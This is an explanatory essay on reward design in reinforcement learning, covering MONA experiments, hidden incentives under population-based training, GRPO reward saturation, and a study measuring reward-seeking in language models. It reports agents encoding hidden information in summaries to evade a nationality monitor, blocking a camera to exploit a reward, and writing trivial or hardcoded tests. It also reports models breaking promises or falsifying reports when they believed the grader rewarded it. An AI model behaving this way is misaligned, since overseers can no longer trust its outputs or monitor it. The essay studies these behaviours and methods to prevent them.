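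Myopic training removes the reward for choosing easy tests, but it doesn't give the model a reason to choose thorough ones. On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out to David Lindner, one of the method's developers, that easy tests are also the shortest to write. Lindner answered that the model did not start out with a habit of writing trivial tests and that nothing in myopic training encouraged one. He also suspected that the copy of Gemini scoring the tests scored thorough ones slightly higher, despite its instructions. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't separate these effects. These effects can't explain the difference between the two methods, though, because both methods started from the same model and used the same scorer.

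### Hiding information from a monitor

In a second experiment, the early action passes hidden information to the later one. The same language model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only that summary. A monitor deducts up to 1 point if the summary refers to the applicant's nationality. The decision earns 1 point if it matches the recorded answer and loses 1 if it doesn't.

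Farquhar and colleagues made up the applications so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected. Checking whether an applicant's income exceeds their expenses gives the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

Over five runs of each method, MONA reached roughly this limit and ordinary training exceeded it. The monitor rarely penalized either, with average penalties below 0.002. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the team changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of summaries, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English.

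The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

To check whether the agent's two steps worked together, they also gave its summaries to a copy of the model that had not been trained on the task. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting the way any reader would react to the tone. Later, the agent did much better than the copy, which means the agent had learned to read its own hints.

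MONA removes the reward for putting hints in the summary, but the agent still gets more reward in the second step if it finds any. Filan asked why the agent didn't learn to use traces of nationality that entered the summary by accident. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training, but was less likely when a hint has to convey more than one fact.

### Looking further ahead on a grid

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both.

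Here, the approval is the value of each position under a policy that pushes in only one box. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of reward the agent counted, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary training). With perfect approval, the agent counting one step behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but over a range of horizons it still usually completed it without blocking the camera. Lindner told Filan that about 5 to 15 steps would work, and that the errors did much less harm than he had expected.

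The team also trained neural networks on this task, ten times with each method. According to figures that Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took from their published data, the outcomes were:

| Training | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A further test started with a network that already blocked the camera every time. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to train a new network. The method can therefore undo the exploit after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

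### Performance, foresight and the size of a step

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. This is an advantage when the reward is faulty, as in the three experiments, but a disadvantage when the reward is right. *MONA* illustrates the disadvantage with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so human overseers would probably not have approved of it.

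Filan doubted that the example is so clear, since Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgements and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea and argued that people can often recognise a good plan they would never have thought of, as he does when he reads a student's research proposal. Farquhar and colleagues proved a modest version of this claim. If approval equals an expert's own expected later reward, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. In January 2025, they advised developers of current systems to rely on better monitoring before resorting to MONA, which they proposed mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

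Overseers can also be misled by their own forecasts. Filan recounts an objection from Richard Ngo about an AI system writing a book. Suppose the overseer reads the first paragraph and correctly predicts a best-seller, but doesn't realise that the book will sell because it is skilful propaganda. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a plan they would reject if they understood it. Filan notes that there is no harm if the overseer foresees both the success and the reason for it, or neither. Lindner thinks overseers will rarely foresee only the success, but accepts that a prediction market could have this problem, because some traders might notice the exploit and bet on a high reward without revealing how the agent would get it.

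MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each of its tests and returned the stored answer. The penalty for each character removed the incentive to do this, but myopic training did not. Flattering a user in a single reply is another example. The length of a step therefore matters. If the venue treated each attendee's whole visit as one step, the rewards at the door and the bar would count together, and the robot would give everyone a wristband again. Lindner recommends the longest step within which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

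Shorter horizons do not guarantee better behaviour, however. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses between two paths, each with three rewards. With the approximate rewards that Lindner gave Filan, the totals are:

| Rewards counted | Upper path: 1, −10, 100 | Lower path: −1, 10, −100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| First two | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| All three | 91 | −91 | Upper |

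The agent that counts only one reward makes the best choice by luck. Such an agent could also take the first step of an exploit because that step happens to have the highest immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim to have ruled out multi-step exploits, since their method only removes the reward for seeking them out.

### How later reward can return

Long-range incentives can return even when each update is myopic, if some other part of the training responds to later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a game in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs half a point immediately and brings a full point at the next step:

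| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

A myopic agent should always defect, and agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method and a discount factor of 0 almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had cooperated at the previous step scored better, so population-based training was more likely to copy it, even though no single update credited it for later reward.

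The same could happen to the wristband robot. Suppose the venue trains many robots myopically but, after each concert, copies the ones with the highest total reward for the evening. A robot that gives everyone a wristband earns about twice as much as a careful one, so if any robot gives out extra wristbands by chance, the venue will copy it.

Q-learning sometimes failed without any copying. With a discount factor of 0, it should estimate only the immediate reward of each action. But the agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. This could make its estimates for cooperating and defecting about equal, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

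As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the game after every step, so another agent benefited from its cooperation. This nearly eliminated the problem in the game, except in some small populations with very frequent copying. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

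Later work on MONA found that an agent could also exploit the approval itself. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the summary's score with the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The training was still myopic, and the agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its later self. But it could influence the copy, and it soon learned to convey nationality through tone again. They therefore recommend basing approval on whether an action seems useful to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. Letting the overseer finish the task in a simulator is riskier than asking it for a prediction, because an agent might nudge the overseer into completing an exploit. If the overseer instead lets the agent finish the real task and uses the resulting reward as approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

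Approval that doesn't depend on real outcomes must still be good enough to teach the task. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by replacing the exact approval with simple statistical models, which estimated from examples whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or the exploit. In the best run, the agent never pushed in both boxes, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole has little chance to discover the exploit, so much longer training could produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

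## Whether trained neural networks behave this way

Most of the results so far assume the agent works out which plan brings the most reward and then follows it. A neural network has no such plan when training begins. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The network may end up acting as a planner would, but reward need not be its goal.

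### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent usually doesn't pursue reward, and that reward instead strengthens whatever processing in the network led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens habits involving those things. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but its training has given it no reason to press the button itself. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner replied that they require the agent to try everything, which no real robot does.

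A wristband robot trained this way could form a habit of giving everyone a wristband without ever predicting a drink sale, because handing out wristbands has usually led to reward later in the evening. At the concert, nobody could tell this robot from a planner. But suppose the bar closes one night and the venue tells the robot. A planner immediately becomes careful, because wristbands no longer lead to drink sales, while the robot with the habit keeps giving them to everyone until further training changes it.

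Turner's argument mainly concerned policy-gradient methods, and he has since qualified it for language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already be able to reason about reward, and training can then strengthen that reasoning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the rival theories about what an AI will come to want share the same justification, which is that an AI with the proposed motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. We can therefore predict an agent's behaviour from its training much better than we can predict its motives. If giving everyone a wristband earns the most reward, training tends to produce a robot that does so, whether out of habit, to sell drinks or to get reward.

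The motive matters more when the training is myopic. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes an AI that wants high reward for the whole episode from one that wants strong reinforcement of each single action. Ordinary training reinforces the choice at the door partly based on the drinks that follow, so both kinds of AI would give everyone a wristband. Under myopic training, the second kind would be careful at the door. The first kind, if it somehow arose, would still have a reason to hand out extra wristbands, although the training would work against it.

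### How policy-gradient training credits an action

After an action a in state s, a policy-gradient method changes the parameters in proportion to

credit × ∇log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to raise what follows it fastest. The result in OpenAI's documentation, that reward from before an action averages out, takes one line to derive. If C is that earlier reward and the credit covers the whole episode, the average contribution of C over the possible actions is

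Σ π(a|s) × C × ∇log π(a|s) = C × Σ ∇π(a|s) = C × ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, and the second because the probabilities always add up to 1. C can move outside the sum because it is the same for every action, which is also why a paid-out component makes no difference to a planner.

For example, suppose the robot has received a penalty of 1 at the door and now serves people with wristbands at the bar 80% of the time. If a single parameter controls this probability in the usual way, serving changes the parameter by 0.2 times the credit and refusing by −0.8 times the credit. The door penalty contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.16 through serving and 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−1) = +0.16 through refusing, and these cancel. The point for a drink contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16 through serving and nothing through refusing, so the robot learns to serve more often.

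At the door, both components come after the action and both count towards its credit. If the robot chooses between actions a and b, and b has probability p, the average push towards b is

p(1 − p) × [E(b) + L(b) − E(a) − L(a)],

where E and L are again the expected early and later rewards. The push is positive exactly when L(b) − L(a) is greater than E(a) − E(b), which is the takeover condition for a planner. For someone who looks like a minor, with p at one half, the push towards giving a wristband is ¼ × 296/300, or about 0.25. The early component alone would push the other way, but only by about 0.0008.

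During training, however, L depends on how the network would currently act in the later stage, which may be far from the best it could do. Suppose an untrained robot serves everyone with the same small probability q, with or without a wristband. A wristband then adds 2q × 297/300 to the expected later reward. If q is below 1/594, this is less than the early cost of 1/300, so training at first pushes the robot to refuse people who look like minors. As the robot learns to serve people with wristbands, this pressure reverses.

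The factor p(1 − p) can also slow the change. A robot that gives a wristband to only one in a thousand people who look like minors rarely observes the result of giving one.

Many developers train language models with a policy-gradient method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, so late tokens also get credit for rewards the answer had already earned. Subtracting the group's average reward preserves the cancellation described above. But GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which depends on every reward in the group, so the cancellation is only approximate.

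### When every answer already earns a component

A component can also stop affecting training because the model has learned to earn it every time. This saturation develops over the course of training, whereas a payout happens within a single task.

GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if training should make the answer more probable:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

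Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths question and earns 1 point for the required format and 1 for a correct result:

| Answer | Format | Correct result | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. Without the format reward, the totals would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages would be the same. They would also be the same if the format reward were 100 points.

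If answer D leaves out part of the format, the totals become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The format reward affects training again, and training now discourages D even though its result is correct. A component that has already been paid out cannot regain its influence this way, but the format reward can, because the model has to earn it with every answer.

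If all four answers earn the same total, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares several ways to recover a learning signal from prompts where every answer earns the same high reward. The most effective was to add wrong answers with plausible mistakes to the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a minor component very influential. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) breaks the variance of a two-part reward into the variance of each part and their covariance. If one part is constant, all the variance comes from the other. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 0.01 for being short. If all four answers are correct and two are short, the totals are 1.01, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Within that group, shortness affects training as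 much as correctness did in the table, despite having a hundredth of the weight.

### Treating each component separately

When answer D broke the format, it got the same advantage as B and C, which had the right format but the wrong result. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loses useful information. Its method calculates an advantage for each component, adds these up, and then rescales the sums across the batch of prompts. Before rescaling, A gets 1.58, B and C get −0.42, and D gets −0.73. A component that every answer earns still adds nothing to the sum.

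Scaling each component separately can cause a different problem when one is almost saturated. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one component's scores differ by only 0.05 from their average. Separate scaling turns these differences, which may be noise, into advantages of about 1.41, close to the 1.73 of a component the model is still learning. *SAW* therefore weights each component by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a nearly constant component gets little weight.

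*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) weights each component's advantage by the standard deviation of its rewards within the group. Multiplying this out gives the same numerator as the plain sum over a different denominator, so the method ranks the answers in a group exactly as the plain sum does but changes how strongly the model learns from each group.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a component's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum:

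new weight = old weight × (1 − s)^γ.

Here s is the share of the possible reward that the model already earns, and γ sets how strongly the weight is reduced (it is not a discount factor). With γ = 0.75, a component at 50% of its maximum keeps 59% of its weight, and one at 95% keeps 11%.

The four groups of researchers report these average accuracies, which are comparable only within a row:

| Study | Task and model | Plain sum | Separate advantages (GDPO) | The study's further method |
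|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Maths, Qwen3 4B | 39.0% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% | 49.9% |

In the last row, the separate method beats the plain sum by 9 points, but in the second row it does far worse. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap with a larger Qwen3 model, although in their tool-calling tests the separate method was slightly more accurate than the plain sum. Wang and colleagues tested the method from *DVAO*, which reached only 40.0% in their setup, below GDPO. So none of these methods is reliably best, and each group's method won in its own comparison.

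Before an easy component saturates, pursuing it can also worsen performance on a harder one. In a maths experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model earned 1 point for a correct result and 1 for keeping within 4,000 tokens. Under both the plain sum and GDPO, it reached the full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO. Training Wang and colleagues' model on the plain sum shortened its answers from about 2,200 tokens to about 830, but reduced its average accuracy from 47.8% to 33.2%.

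Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference to how often a larger model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Whether a mastered skill lasts

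A saturated component no longer pushes the model to improve, nor does it prevent the skill from getting worse. While every sampled answer has the right format, training for correctness could make format errors more likely, and the format reward can correct this only after some sampled answers fail. If a model breaks the format in 1% of its answers, only about 4% of groups of four will contain a failure. The correction is strong in those groups, since a single failure in an otherwise equal group of four gets an advantage of −1.73.

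In the experiments, models mostly kept a skill as long as its reward stayed in the sum. He and colleagues found that when they reduced the weight of a nearly saturated correctness reward, the model learned correctness essentially as before and learned the format faster. Wang and colleagues' method improved maths accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. With their method, at most 1.7% of answers were too long, but this share was higher than with GDPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons. In a programming test, their model passed more test cases on Codeforces problems (12.9% against 10.6%), but slightly more of its programs crashed or failed to compile. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the model to preserve what it has mastered.

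An average can also hide the start of a decline. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiment, the average length score stayed nearly perfect under the plain sum, but the longest answers in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps.

Removing the reward altogether did more harm. Jiang and colleagues' smaller maths model kept within its length limit in 90.4% of answers before training. Training on accuracy alone reduced this to 77.8%, while including the length reward raised it to 96.4%. The larger model started at 94.3% and fell to 63.5% with accuracy alone, but rose to 98.7% with the length reward. These results show that a skill can fade when nothing rewards it. They don't show how quickly a skill learned from a saturated reward would fade, because the models already wrote fairly short answers before training.

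### Measuring whether a model pursues reward

These experiments concern what models learn to do, and do not establish whether the models act on beliefs about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this directly. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs.

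A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developers want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks, about 20 million tokens for each copy. In one copy's documents, the grader favours a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, called a comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, and never show a model acting on it, so the models have no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

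grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to name an opposing party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might attribute the same preference to users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the user and the grader conflicted.

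They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

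Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
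|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so Højmark and colleagues think the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

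These results limit how far Turner's objection applies to current language models. A fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would not change so much with beliefs about the grader. But reward may not be the model's final goal, because the definition also covers a model that seeks approval as a means to something else. The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. A model that shows no gap may have failed to recall the documents.

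### Early reward, later reward and the missing test

The planning argument applies only if a model adapts its behaviour to what it believes will bring reward, which the late o3 checkpoint did in some tasks. The model must also foresee how an early action changes later reward, and accept an early loss for a larger later gain. The main experiments by Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewards, but not when it settles each part of the reward. A model could do what the grader rewards at every step and still never give up an early component for a later one.

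The experiments with several rewards track components that a model masters early in training, such as length or format. They do not test how a model behaves once it can no longer change a component halfway through a task. The closest evidence comes from MONA's programming experiment, in which ordinary training led a language model to write easy tests for its own later code. A later reward shaped an earlier action, but the experiment does not show whether the model planned this or had only acquired a habit.

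None of these studies directly tests whether a model changes its behaviour because an early reward component has already been awarded. A direct test could give two copies of a model the same two-stage task, after teaching one that its early choice affects the later score and the other that it does not. A model that plans to maximise reward would give up early reward only if it had been taught that the choice affects the later score, while a model acting from habit would do so in both cases. The test could also vary whether the early score can still be changed during the second stage. A planning model would go back to improve that score only if it could still be changed.
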